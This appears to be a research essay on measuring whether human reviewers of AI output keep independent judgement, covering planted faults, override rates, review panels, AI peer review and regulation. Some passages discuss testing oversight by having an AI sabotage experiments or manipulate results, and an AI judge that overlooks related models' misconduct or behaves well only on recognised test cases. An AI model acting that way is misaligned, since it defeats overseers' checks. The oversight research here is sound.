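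The machine's error rate is an estimate. If auditors check 200 randomly chosen outputs and find ten errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%. 1,000 outputs could therefore contain 27 to 90 errors, so a reviewer who made ten overrides let through at least 17 errors at the low end of that range and at least 80 at the high end. If the auditors use the same AI as the reviewers, they may miss the same errors, which would make both the machine and the reviewers look better than they are. Defects found later provide another check, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record when people discover them and what kind of review the output had received.

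Ghanem states that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, but this is too strict for small batches. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, and a perfect reviewer would then override nothing. For 500 outputs, that chance is below 1%, and a record without overrides becomes hard to excuse.

### Confidence and escalation

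Ghanem's indicators do not include how confident reviewers are or how often they escalate cases. To measure all three qualities, an institution would have to add calibration and the hit and false-alarm rates for escalated cases.

An institution should measure discrimination, the ability to tell classes apart, alongside calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people estimated probabilities in a two-way classification task before, during and after exposure to an AI. One group saw an AI whose estimates were too cautious. Afterwards, the calibration error component of this group's Brier score, for which 0 is perfect, fell by 0.020 to 0.041. Participants gave fewer extreme probabilities, much like the AI, but were little or no better at telling the two classes apart. Calibration essentially did not change in two other groups, whose AI was better calibrated or gave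 only categories. An institution that measured only calibration might conclude that the first group's judgement had improved, when its members had mainly become more cautious.

### Asking reviewers about their own thinking

Catch rates and overrides show what a reviewer decided but little about how she decided it. Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025), in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, propose a questionnaire to measure cognitive engagement, which means critical thinking and reflection during a decision. Researchers can also study it by recording brain activity or pupil size, but most institutions lack the necessary equipment and expertise.

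Fischer and Schraffenberger collected seven existing scales, mainly from education and healthcare, and adapted some of their items. On one scale, students report how often they use technology to compare several sources of information. In the adapted item, decision-makers report whether the decision-support system helped them to do so. Other items cover exploring alternatives, evaluating the recommendation and understanding its risks. Fischer and Schraffenberger still have to select the final items and test whether the new scale is reliable and measures what it should.

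Many items measure how much the system *helped* the person think. They may be useful for comparing systems, but a reviewer who thought hard despite an unhelpful system would get a low score. Other items measure how confident people are that they understand a recommendation. Fischer and Schraffenberger cite research that links confidence to more critical thinking and less reliance on such systems. However, the pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more.

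People also often fail to notice an AI's influence, so they can't report it accurately. Questions about specific actions may work better. The programmers who checked an agent's code rated their thoroughness higher on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, even though their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed it. One existing scale includes the item "I checked the AI suggestions for errors". Fischer and Schraffenberger think this scale focuses too much on the system's output, but that focus suits a reviewer whose job is to check that output. A sensible test of any such scale would be whether people who score higher catch more planted faults.

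### Following reviewers over months of use

Most experiments last an hour or two, while evaluators may use the same AI tools for months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance accounted for how behaviour changes with repeated use. They define four effects that a longer trial should estimate. Suppose four groups of evaluators judge similar items after six months, with the following accuracy.

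| Use of AI | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time today | 86% |
| Throughout, including today | 82% |
| Throughout, but not today | 76% |

The *immediate effect* compares first-time users with people who never had AI, and here it is a gain of six points. The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with first-time users, and is a loss of four points. These add up to the *global effect*, a gain of two points from always having AI rather than never having it. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the AI with those who never had it, and is minus four points, which would indicate a loss of skill.

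An ordinary trial that compared only the "always" and "never" groups would show the two-point gain but not the larger initial benefit or the loss of skill. The Polish colonoscopy study could not isolate this loss because it had no control group.

A negative habituation effect could mean that reviewers have begun to trust the AI too much, or that they have grown tired of it and started to ignore good advice. The effect alone can't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews. Planted cases could also distinguish the two, because reviewers who trust the AI too much will accept more wrong advice, while those who have stopped listening will reject more correct advice.

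To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns each person to always have AI, never have it, start using it at some later point or stop using it at some later point. With 12 monthly periods, there are 24 such patterns, so the trial needs at least 24 people, one per pattern. With so few, differences between individuals could easily obscure the effects. Spreading people across many patterns also leaves fewer people for estimating the global effect, so when participants are scarce, Wang and Baiocchi recommend simply comparing people who always have AI with people who never have it.

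Researchers often use a cheaper design that randomly assigns AI help to each person item by item. Wang and Baiocchi show that this usually gives a biased estimate of the global effect if past use affects later decisions. Someone who had AI help on half of the earlier items is only partly habituated to it, and her unaided judgements may already have changed. They demonstrate the bias mathematically for growing automation bias, growing fatigue with alerts, and gradual improvement in knowing when to rely on the AI.

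The proposed design assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, but developers may replace an evaluator's tools several times a year. It also assumes that one person's use of AI doesn't affect another's decisions, which is doubtful in a team that discusses its cases. Wang and Baiocchi developed the design for systems that recommend a single decision. They say that many language models fall outside this scope but that the same concepts apply.

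### When reviewers know what counts

If an institution turns an indicator into a target, reviewers can meet the target without reviewing any better. If Fay were told to override as often as the machine errs, she could reject 40 correct outputs at random and match Gus's figures. She could meet a minimum review time by leaving files open, and a required disagreement rate by entering careless first judgements. Even an honest reviewer who knows that the institution expects a 5% error rate may start to see errors in borderline cases.

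Combining indicators makes them harder to game. If a reviewer overrode the AI at random, her false-alarm rate on items without faults would rise, and if she made careless first judgements, her accuracy on items with planted faults would fall. But a determined reviewer can still adapt to any fixed set of measures, which is another reason to change the planted faults and have someone read a sample of cases. The institution should also check that its other targets don't penalize careful work. For example, if a reviewer must clear 60 files a day, each thorough check lowers her measured productivity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises that, where managers measure output, overriding the machine should not harm a reviewer's career.

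Monitoring also takes up reviewers' time and can make their work worse. If planted faults make up 5% of the items, reviewers spend about 5% of their time on material used only for monitoring. Reviewers who expect a trap may escalate defensively or stop admitting doubt to their managers, and losing those honest reports would damage what the institution wanted to measure. Feeling watched may also have some benefit, as with the physician who spent more time on a patient because the AI seemed to be judging the decision, but it is unclear how long that would last.

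Chraibi Kaadoud stresses that she doesn't want to rank people. She sees monitoring one's own thinking as a skill that varies with training, workload and working conditions, so an experienced surgeon may be well calibrated in the operating theatre but vulnerable to automation bias elsewhere. This is a good argument for reporting results by team and using them to adjust workloads or training. Another reason to report by team is that 20 planted faults are too few to judge one person fairly. However, a team average could hide one reviewer who has stopped checking altogether, so an institution might follow up a very low individual score with a longer test before drawing any conclusion.

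The following table lists these indicators together with those for calibration, escalation and synthetic consensus.

| Indicator | Quality measured | Need for ground truth | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted faults, without AI | Competence | Yes, supplied by the planted faults | Planted faults may differ from real errors |
| Catch rate on planted faults in everyday work | Vigilance | Yes, supplied by the planted faults | Reviewers may suspect a test, and small samples hide moderate declines |
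| Review time against time available | Opportunity to check | No | A fast review can be skilled or careless |
| Share of decisions with a prior judgement | Independence from the AI's verdict | No | Reviewers can enter placeholders |
| Disagreement rate | Independence from the AI's verdict | Only to interpret it | The rate also falls when the AI improves |
| Override rate against machine error rate | Willingness to correct the AI | Yes, for the error rate | Wrong overrides count as much as right ones |
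| Calibration and discrimination | Accuracy of stated confidence | Yes | Caution alone can improve calibration |
| Hit and false-alarm rates for escalation | Readiness to pass doubt on | Yes | Results depend on which cases reach the reviewer |
| Coincident-failure ratio | Overlap with the AI's errors | Yes | Difficult items raise it without any influence from the AI |
| Response to copied and independent verdicts | Resistance to synthetic consensus | No, but the tester must control the sources | Labelled copies make the test too easy |
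| Self-report scale | Cognitive engagement | No | People often fail to notice the AI's influence |
| Habituation and skilling effects | Change with repeated use of AI | Yes | Estimates need many reviewers and an AI that stays the same |

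## Measuring review institutions as well as reviewers

These indicators mostly describe individual reviewers. But a safety institute, a company's review board or a journal reaches its verdict through several people, and that verdict can be wrong even when each of them is good at the job.

### Good reviewers on a bad panel

Suppose an institute plants the same 20 faults in material that five reviewers check separately, and sets a pass mark of 75%. Each reviewer catches 16 faults and passes. Two panels with these scores could still differ in how many faults they catch as a group. On the first, all five reviewers rely on the same AI assistant, which never detects missing tests, so they all miss the same four faults. On the second, everyone catches the 15 obvious faults and each reviewer also catches a different one of the five difficult ones, so together they catch all 20.

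| Panel | Caught by each reviewer | Caught if a majority must flag the fault | Caught if one flag is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same blind spot | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Different blind spots | 16 | 15 | 20 |

If the reviewers' misses were independent, all five would miss the same fault about once in 3,000 times. In the first panel, all five miss it one time in five. The second panel's reviewers together catch every fault, but their majority vote catches fewer than any one of them does alone, because only one reviewer spots each difficult fault and the other four always outvote that reviewer.

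The institute can tell the panels apart only by comparing which faults each person missed, so at least some of the planted faults must be the same for everyone. The first panel needs a check that doesn't depend on the shared assistant, while the second needs a better way to handle a lone objection. If a single flag decided the verdict and each reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, independently of the others, the panel would reject 23% of sound items, compared with about 0.1% under a majority vote. A lone flag could instead trigger a closer look, as it does at some breast screening centres.

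Researchers can also test whole teams directly. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how well teams assess whether social science results can be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, but not better than human-only teams.

### Between the finding and the verdict

A correct finding can also disappear after a reviewer has made it. Someone usually merges several people's notes into one draft, and a doubt that only one of them raised is easy to cut. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) shows how findings can be lost even without a deadline or office politics. It describes an AI system that examines a research paper in five stages, each looking for a different kind of weakness, then combines the results into one review. In a test on altered copies of published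 papers, which included 154 planted errors about a paper's significance, the stage responsible for these errors caught 53% of them, but the finished review mentioned only 45%.

An institution can look for such losses in its own reports without knowing who was right. It would calculate what share of the concerns that reviewers recorded either reached the final report or received a written answer. This works only if reviewers write their notes before they see a shared draft. If they only comment on a draft, especially one that an AI wrote, they may never record the concerns it left out.

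Deadlines can also make individual test scores misleading. If AI agents triple the number of items to check and the deadline stays the same, a reviewer who passed her test at 18 minutes per item has only six. She is as able as before, but she no longer works under the conditions in which she was tested.

### What AI companies could count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies automate their own research and how this affects oversight. Its main concern is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Even if its reviewers don't change, a company can widen this gap by producing more AI-generated work or giving AI more important decisions.

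Four of the metrics bear directly on review. The table gives their feasibility and main limits as Chan and colleagues describe them.

| Metric | Source of the data | Feasibility | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff survey at each decision | Low to moderate | Answers are subjective, staff may understate AI's role, and the survey doesn't measure the quality of decisions |
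| Researchers' time spent on oversight | Software that classifies on-screen activity | Moderate | Time is a poor guide to quality, and the software misses mental effort and work away from the screen |
| Defects by level of human review | Records that follow a sample of AI outputs | Low to moderate | Companies may define defects and reviews differently, and some defects surface late or never |
| Number of AI researchers | Personnel records | Moderate to high | Funding, the labour market and company strategy also affect it |

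The survey on *high-stakes decisions* would cover choices such as launching a large training run or deploying a model. Staff would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted without much change. These distinctions matter because an AI can shape a decision before it recommends anything. As in the farming trial, though, staff may leave out that influence without meaning to hide it, so companies could check a sample of answers against the conversation logs. Chan and colleagues consider this survey one of the easiest places to start measuring oversight, but they rate its feasibility as low to moderate, partly because a company must first define which decisions count as high-stakes.

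*Time spent on oversight* should be reported alongside the number of AI outputs reviewed. If researchers double the hours they spend reviewing while the number of outputs triples, each output gets a third less attention. Chan and colleagues also warn that a researcher may spend less time on a task but find it more tiring, in which case the recorded hours would wrongly suggest a lighter workload. The time-tracking software would itself use AI to sort people's activities, and employees may object to it on privacy grounds.

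Measuring *defects by level of review* comes closest to showing whether review works, and takes the most effort. For randomly selected outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, a company would record what kind of human review each received, how much AI assisted with the review, and when any defects were found. Chan and colleagues note that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors, so a low defect count doesn't prove the work is sound.

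The comparison can also mislead because companies tend to review risky work more carefully. Suppose a company approves 900 routine outputs without review, and 2% of them have defects. It closely reviews 100 risky outputs, of which 20% have defects before review, and the reviewers fix half of these. Defects remain in 10% of the reviewed outputs, five times the rate among the unreviewed ones, even though review halved their defect rate. To measure the benefit fairly, the company would have to randomly assign similar outputs to different levels of review.

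A fall in headcount could leave fewer people to oversee the AI, but oversight could also weaken while headcount holds steady. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may keep or even add researchers while some essential tasks still need a person. They also warn that people who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. Suppose 12 reviewers check an AI's work, and three of them could still do it without AI. If two of those three leave, headcount falls by 17%, but the number who can work unaided falls by 67%. Periodic tests without AI would reveal the second drop, which personnel records would miss.

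Another of the 14 metrics tests the institution as a whole. A company would instruct an AI to sabotage experiments or manipulate evaluation results in a sealed copy of its research environment, then count how many attempts its oversight catches. This test includes the handovers between monitors, reviewers and managers, which tests of individual reviewers leave out. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate and point out that a sealed environment is less realistic.

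Most of these figures would come from the companies, which might understate how much they automate if they fear government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect the data. They also acknowledge that many of the metrics lag behind events. By the time defects rise, a company may already have lost the staff who could have found them sooner.

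### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some that sort job applicants. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them. An AI that grades another model's transcripts doesn't obviously belong in this class, so the article may not cover most evaluators of AI, but it still shows what lawmakers thought human oversight should involve.

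Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examine the version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament approved in 2024. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to depend on a system's output automatically or too heavily.

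Awareness is a weak requirement, because people can know about a bias and still show it. In the bridge dilemma experiment, advice influenced people who knew it came from a chatbot. The article doesn't require companies to measure how often their overseers accept wrong output. Sterz and colleagues instead criticise its requirements as vague and uneven, and they see no good reason to single out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and many other biases can also undermine oversight. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they could fail in court if they don't meet the article's general requirement that oversight be effective.

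Sterz and colleagues propose defining effective oversight as oversight by someone who can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has self-control, and has intentions that fit the role. Automation bias can weaken all of these except the power to change the outcome. A system can remove that power too if it leaves the overseer too little time to intervene.

The definition describes a person, but her institution controls many of the things that Sterz and colleagues think help or hinder her. For example, a manager who must both fill a post and check the hiring software for unfairness has conflicting duties. Accountability may make a reviewer pay more attention if she has to justify her decisions, but if she must file a report for every override, she may let through an error that she finds hard to explain. An institution could test for this by comparing override rates before and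 after it introduces this requirement, using planted faults to check that errors haven't become rarer.

Sterz and colleagues don't say how to measure their four conditions or how much of each is enough. They mention a stricter proposal from Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight. He wanted evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do so.

### What evaluators' own guidance asks for

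The most relevant official guidance is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the EU. *Best Practice* advises third-party evaluators on automated tests, including those graded by AI. It recommends that they check the AI grader for bias and calibration, and validate its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It recommends the same for AI tools that scan transcripts for cheating.

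The guidance doesn't call for similar evidence about the people who supply those human judgements, or for them to judge before seeing the AI's scores. That omission could make validation meaningless. Suppose an AI grader is right on 85% of pass-or-fail items and a person working alone is right on 90%, with independent errors. They would agree on 78% of items. If the person sees the AI's grade first and switches to it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 89%, which makes the grader look much better validated even though it hasn't improved.

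The document also leaves out expert assessments, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, all of which can depend heavily on human judgement. Further guidance from the network may cover some of this, since UK AISI expects it to pay particular attention to agents.

Practitioners have looked for common standards using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes one such project, Evals-Consensus, which registered its procedure in advance and sought participants from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the project has since issued its first guidance, which recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining,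 using and reporting evaluations. As the digest summarises them, the recommendations concern the tests rather than the condition of the people who run them.

In a Delphi process like the project's, participants give their first answers before they see the group's, so the organisers can measure how far the summary moved each person and whether a minority gave up its view without a new argument. Most review panels keep no such record. A systematic review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which fed into what was probably the same Delphi process, had two reviewers at every step because much of the work relied on subjective judgement.

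Other proposals would make institutions disclose more about their evaluators. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that every evaluation report state who the auditors were, what access they had, how the institution protected the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. It found that most existing reports left out auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers' system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR and the research organisation RAND, published minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations in 2025. The European AI Office endorsed the key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

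Disclosing evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest would help readers judge their competence and honesty, but would reveal little about whether they stay calibrated and independent when they rely on AI. A report could also include how many reviewers saw an AI's verdict before forming their own, which AI tools they shared, and what proportion of planted faults the team caught. Neither Article 14 nor the network's guidance requires any of these.

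### Peer review, where the records are best

Scientific peer review offers more evidence than AI evaluation does, because conferences collect several judgements of each paper from thousands of people. It also shows how hard it is for an institution to know which tools its reviewers use. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2026 report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, forbids reviewers to share submissions with any language model it hasn't approved (*Main Track Handbook*).

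This rule has good reasons behind it, including confidentiality, but it gives reviewers who break it a reason not to disclose their AI use. An editor who receives three similar reviews can't tell whether the reviewers reached the same view independently or consulted the same model. An anonymous survey could estimate how common undeclared use is, but it couldn't identify which reviews were affected.

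The organisers of AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of another large AI conference, used AI openly. They had received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited a committee of over 28,000 people. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

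Several of the conference's rules could limit synthetic consensus. Everyone could see from the label that the review came from an AI. The AI did not replace any human reviewer, and it gave no score or recommendation, so reviewers had no number to anchor on. But the reviewers and senior committee members who handled a paper could all read the same AI review, so an error in it could mislead several of them at once.

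AAAI had also promised that human experts would review everything the AI wrote, which would take one person about 1,900 hours at five minutes per review. According to Biswas and colleagues, the organisers manually inspected early outputs from a first batch of 30% of the papers. An automated critic later assessed each finished review, and a person inspected its critical judgements for problems such as a revealed author's name. Committee members also read the AI reviews, but to judge papers rather than to audit the reviews, though their reading might count as the remaining human check.

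### What the AAAI-26 survey can show

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires on human and AI reviews. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a five-point scale). They also thought AI reviews emphasized minor issues more and contained somewhat more technical errors of their own. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

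About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% agreed that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed.

The low figure of 13.8% could mean that reviewers kept their independence, or that they ignored valid criticism. It could also be too low, since people often don't notice how advice has influenced them. For papers that reached the second phase, the questionnaire went out when authors began to respond to their reviews, so it missed any influence during the later committee discussion that preceded final decisions.

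The pilot can't show how the AI reviews affected decisions either, because every paper received one. A randomised trial like the one Gans suggests for journals would have provided a comparison group. With this many papers, giving an AI review to a random half would probably have been enough to detect a 1.5 percentage point difference in acceptance rates, assuming the conference accepted about a fifth of the papers.

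### How an AI review directs attention

An AI review can also affect what people look for, even if it doesn't change their verdict. The network of AI institutes warns of a similar effect in AI testing. Evaluators who decide to automate grading come under pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they most wanted to know.

The AAAI-26 system was uneven in this way. In the test with altered papers, its finished reviews caught 76% of planted errors in correctness and 75% of those in a paper's evaluations, but only 45% of those about significance. These figures are a rough guide to how it performs on real papers, because one model planted the errors and another judged whether the reviews had found them. But the survey's written comments fit the pattern, as the most common complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance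 and impact.

If an AI review lists a dozen technical points, a committee may spend its discussion on those and never ask whether the paper matters. Some survey respondents worried that authors would write for the AI's preferences at the expense of scientific quality, and others feared a long-term decline in reviewing skill. But reviewers who trust the AI to check the equations could instead spend more time on significance, where they have the advantage over the AI. The survey can't show which of these happened at AAAI-26. Researchers could find out by comparing how much of each human review deals with significance when reviewers have an AI review and when they don't.

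NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* could supply some of this evidence. It compares reviewers under different conditions, including using a language model with minimal guidance and using one with more structured guidance. The organisers log everything that reviewers and the model write to each other. Area chairs, the senior members who oversee a group of papers, then assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from.

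The logs could show whether a criticism came from the reviewer or the model, which the AAAI-26 questionnaire could not. But even if each review is excellent, the panel may be poor if all the reviews contain the same model's opinion. To detect that, the organisers would have to assign several reviewers of the same paper to the same condition and compare how often they make the same mistakes. Participants know that the conference records their conversations, so they may use the model more carefully than reviewers who consult one in secret.

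## When deference to AI is justified, and what protects independent judgement

Planted faults, prior judgements and repeat tests all take up reviewers' time, so an institution needs a good reason to care whether its reviewers think independently. The argument for protecting their independence has four premises:

1. A human check adds value only if the person's errors differ from the AI's.
2. Relying on the AI makes their errors more alike.
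3. An institution can measure this change.
4. It can prevent the change at an acceptable cost.

The opposing argument is that if the AI judges better, a reviewer who defers to it will be right more often.

### What a weaker judge can add

A reviewer can correct an AI's errors only if she doesn't make all the same ones herself and can tell when she is right and the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and a reviewer working alone answers 80% correctly, with independent errors. They disagree on 230 questions, and she is right on only 40 of those. Unless she can tell which 40, she does best by accepting the AI's answer every time, so her review doesn't change any answers.

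The reviewer's judgement is still useful if the institution rechecks the items on which she and the AI disagree. Those 230 items contain 40 of the AI's 50 errors, so a specialist could find 80% of the errors by rechecking 23% of the items. If the reviewer had first adopted the AI's answer in a random half of cases, the specialist would receive 115 items containing only 20 errors. An institution can therefore be right to follow the AI in most final verdicts and still need reviewers who form their own view first.

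People and AI seem to notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. At least one of the three AI reviewers criticised the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point as only 46%. Even among the human criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported, the AIs matched only 59%. Of the AI criticisms, 26% had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which limited how many human ones they could match, and newer models might match more.

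### When more similar errors are a good sign

There is strong evidence that reliance makes judgements more alike. For example, analysts followed their agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time. But more similar errors aren't always harmful. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 80 of 100 questions and an AI is right on 90, and both are wrong on the same two questions. If she learns to accept the AI's answer only when it is right, and otherwise keeps her own, she makes two errors. If she copies every answer, she makes ten. In both cases, the AI makes every error she makes.

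The coincident-failure ratio, calculated from her final verdicts, is 10 in both cases, so it can't distinguish ideal reliance from blind copying. The number of AI errors she catches does distinguish them, since she catches eight in the first case and none in the second.

Planted errors and randomised advice can both measure the effect of reliance, but they need too many cases to give a precise result for one person. The premise about measurement therefore holds fairly well for groups and poorly for individuals.

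### AI reviews that beat strong human ones

The argument for deferring applies even to diligent reviewers. In the example with 230 disagreements, a reviewer who insisted on her own answers would gain 40 correct ones and lose 190. If the answers affected people's safety, insisting on her own would do harm.

Some of the best recent evidence for deferring to AI comes from peer review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a prompt written for the task and web search. GPT-5.5,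 from a different company, then compared the reviews blind. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times.

AI reviews written with web search won 132 of 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In that test, GPT-5.5 was given only the reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the AI still won at least 132 comparisons when GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript.

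Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that an AI did the judging. The objection has some force because AI graders tend to favour models that make similar mistakes. King and Worthington had Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI's style, and the rewritten reviews still won no comparisons. A preference for AI prose therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but the reviewing and judging models might also prioritise the same criticisms.

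King and Worthington's best reply is that three former journal editors, also judging blind, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. However, the editors hadn't read the manuscripts, and Li doubts they could judge scientific depth without doing so. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The 30 judgements also covered only ten pairs of reviews. 新智元 (2026), in *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍*, highlights that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 (87%) more than with each other (80%). But GPT-5.5 chose the AI review almost every time, so the 87% is just the rate at which the editors chose it too (26 of 30).

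In a separate check, an AI checker compared reviewers' claims with the manuscripts. It judged 15.9% of the assessed human claims wrong, against 5.5% of those in the AI reviews written without tools. People rechecked 90 of its decisions and disagreed with three, all cases where the checker had wrongly faulted Claude. This is good evidence that the AI reviewer misread papers less often than the human reviewers did. But the check counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example when a reviewer complained of a missing test that the paper did include. It could therefore miss criticisms based on a misunderstanding of how a field works.

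The result was closer in the study of *Nature*-family papers, where specialists judged the criticisms. They rated 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer as correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AIs. The AIs' common failings included a limited grasp of subfield conventions, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. Specialists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. The three AIs were older than Opus 4.8, so current AI can probably write more useful feedback on many papers than a good human expert.

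This result doesn't settle who should decide what to publish. Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that it concerns improving papers, and that choosing which ones to publish is a different job for which someone must be accountable. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if many journals relied on AI. They compared AI reviews with human ones, but an institution deciding whether to keep its human reviewers would need to compare AI alone with AI and people together.

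### Teams against their better member

Adding a person to an AI can lower accuracy. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

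Two experiments described earlier fit this pattern. In one, critical-care physicians were better than the sepsis model and may have gained from its advice. In the other, freelancers researched questions on law and surgery but did no better than the model they were checking.

As models improve, a person's input will make the answer worse on more tasks. This is a strong argument for deferring to AI on questions such as whether a report's figures match its tables. But in nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis, the person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. They provide little evidence about arrangements in which two judgements are made separately and a third person reviews any conflict between them.

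The argument for deferring to AI also depends on a standard by which its judgement is better. In the farming trial, both options were defensible, so neither the agent nor the analyst could be more accurate about which to choose. An institution may still want the agent to write the code and find mistakes, while its own staff decide how to weight the farms.

### When the AI itself is in question

Evaluators often have to judge whether an AI is trustworthy, and they may use the same model or a relative of it to help. When they do, that model's high accuracy elsewhere is a poor reason to defer to it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a kind of rule-breaking that an AI judge mistakes for diligence because it was trained on the same data as the model under test. The judge clears all 1,000 and is right about 98% of them. A human reviewer catches half of the rule-breaking and wrongly flags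 5% of the clean transcripts, so she is right about 94%. The judge is more accurate overall, but anyone who defers to it will miss all 20 cases the evaluation was meant to find.

A good track record tells us something only if an untrustworthy judge would have been less likely to produce it:

odds that the judge is trustworthy after seeing its record = odds before × (probability of the record if trustworthy / probability of the record if not)

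An AI judge that tends to overlook misconduct by related models could be as good at mathematics as one that doesn't. If so, a thousand correct proofs would not change the odds that a judge is unbiased. Testing it on planted misconduct by related models can change those odds a great deal. Suppose an unbiased judge would catch 90% of cases and a biased one 40%. If the judge catches 18 of 20, the odds that it is unbiased rise about 60,000-fold.

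An institution can gain some confidence in an AI judge by testing it with planted cases on the matter in dispute. But if a biased judge could recognise those cases and behave well on them, it would pass as often as a sound one, so a pass would be little evidence that the judge is sound. The institution would then need evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a log from a separate system or a person's reading of the transcripts.

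A human reader provides independent evidence only if she understands the transcripts and hasn't taken her view from a related AI. When the work is too difficult for anyone to check unaided, some AI help is unavoidable. It makes sense to limit that help to steps that people can verify, such as finding the lines in a log where a file was deleted.

### Judgement before verdict

In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), people judged defendants in simulated cases with support from a supposed AI. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before judging for themselves. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* uses these results to argue against the common practice of showing evaluators an AI's score and asking them to correct it. Evaluation teams often feed these corrections back to the AI judge, so it can learn from scores that a reviewer has merely approved.

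Asking people for their own judgement first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people must think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 participants. In one, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, and in the others they had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so reviewers may look for ways around them.

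These experiments didn't test professional evaluators. In the experiments with pathologists and teaching experts, everyone judged alone first, so the results can't show how much this order helps. In the farming trial, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that when the agent disagreed, analysts often gave up a preference they had already stated. Recording a reviewer's first judgement preserves evidence of what she thought, even if she later gives it up. An institution could use that record to send every case where the first judgement conflicts with the AI to someone else, whatever the reviewer finally decides.

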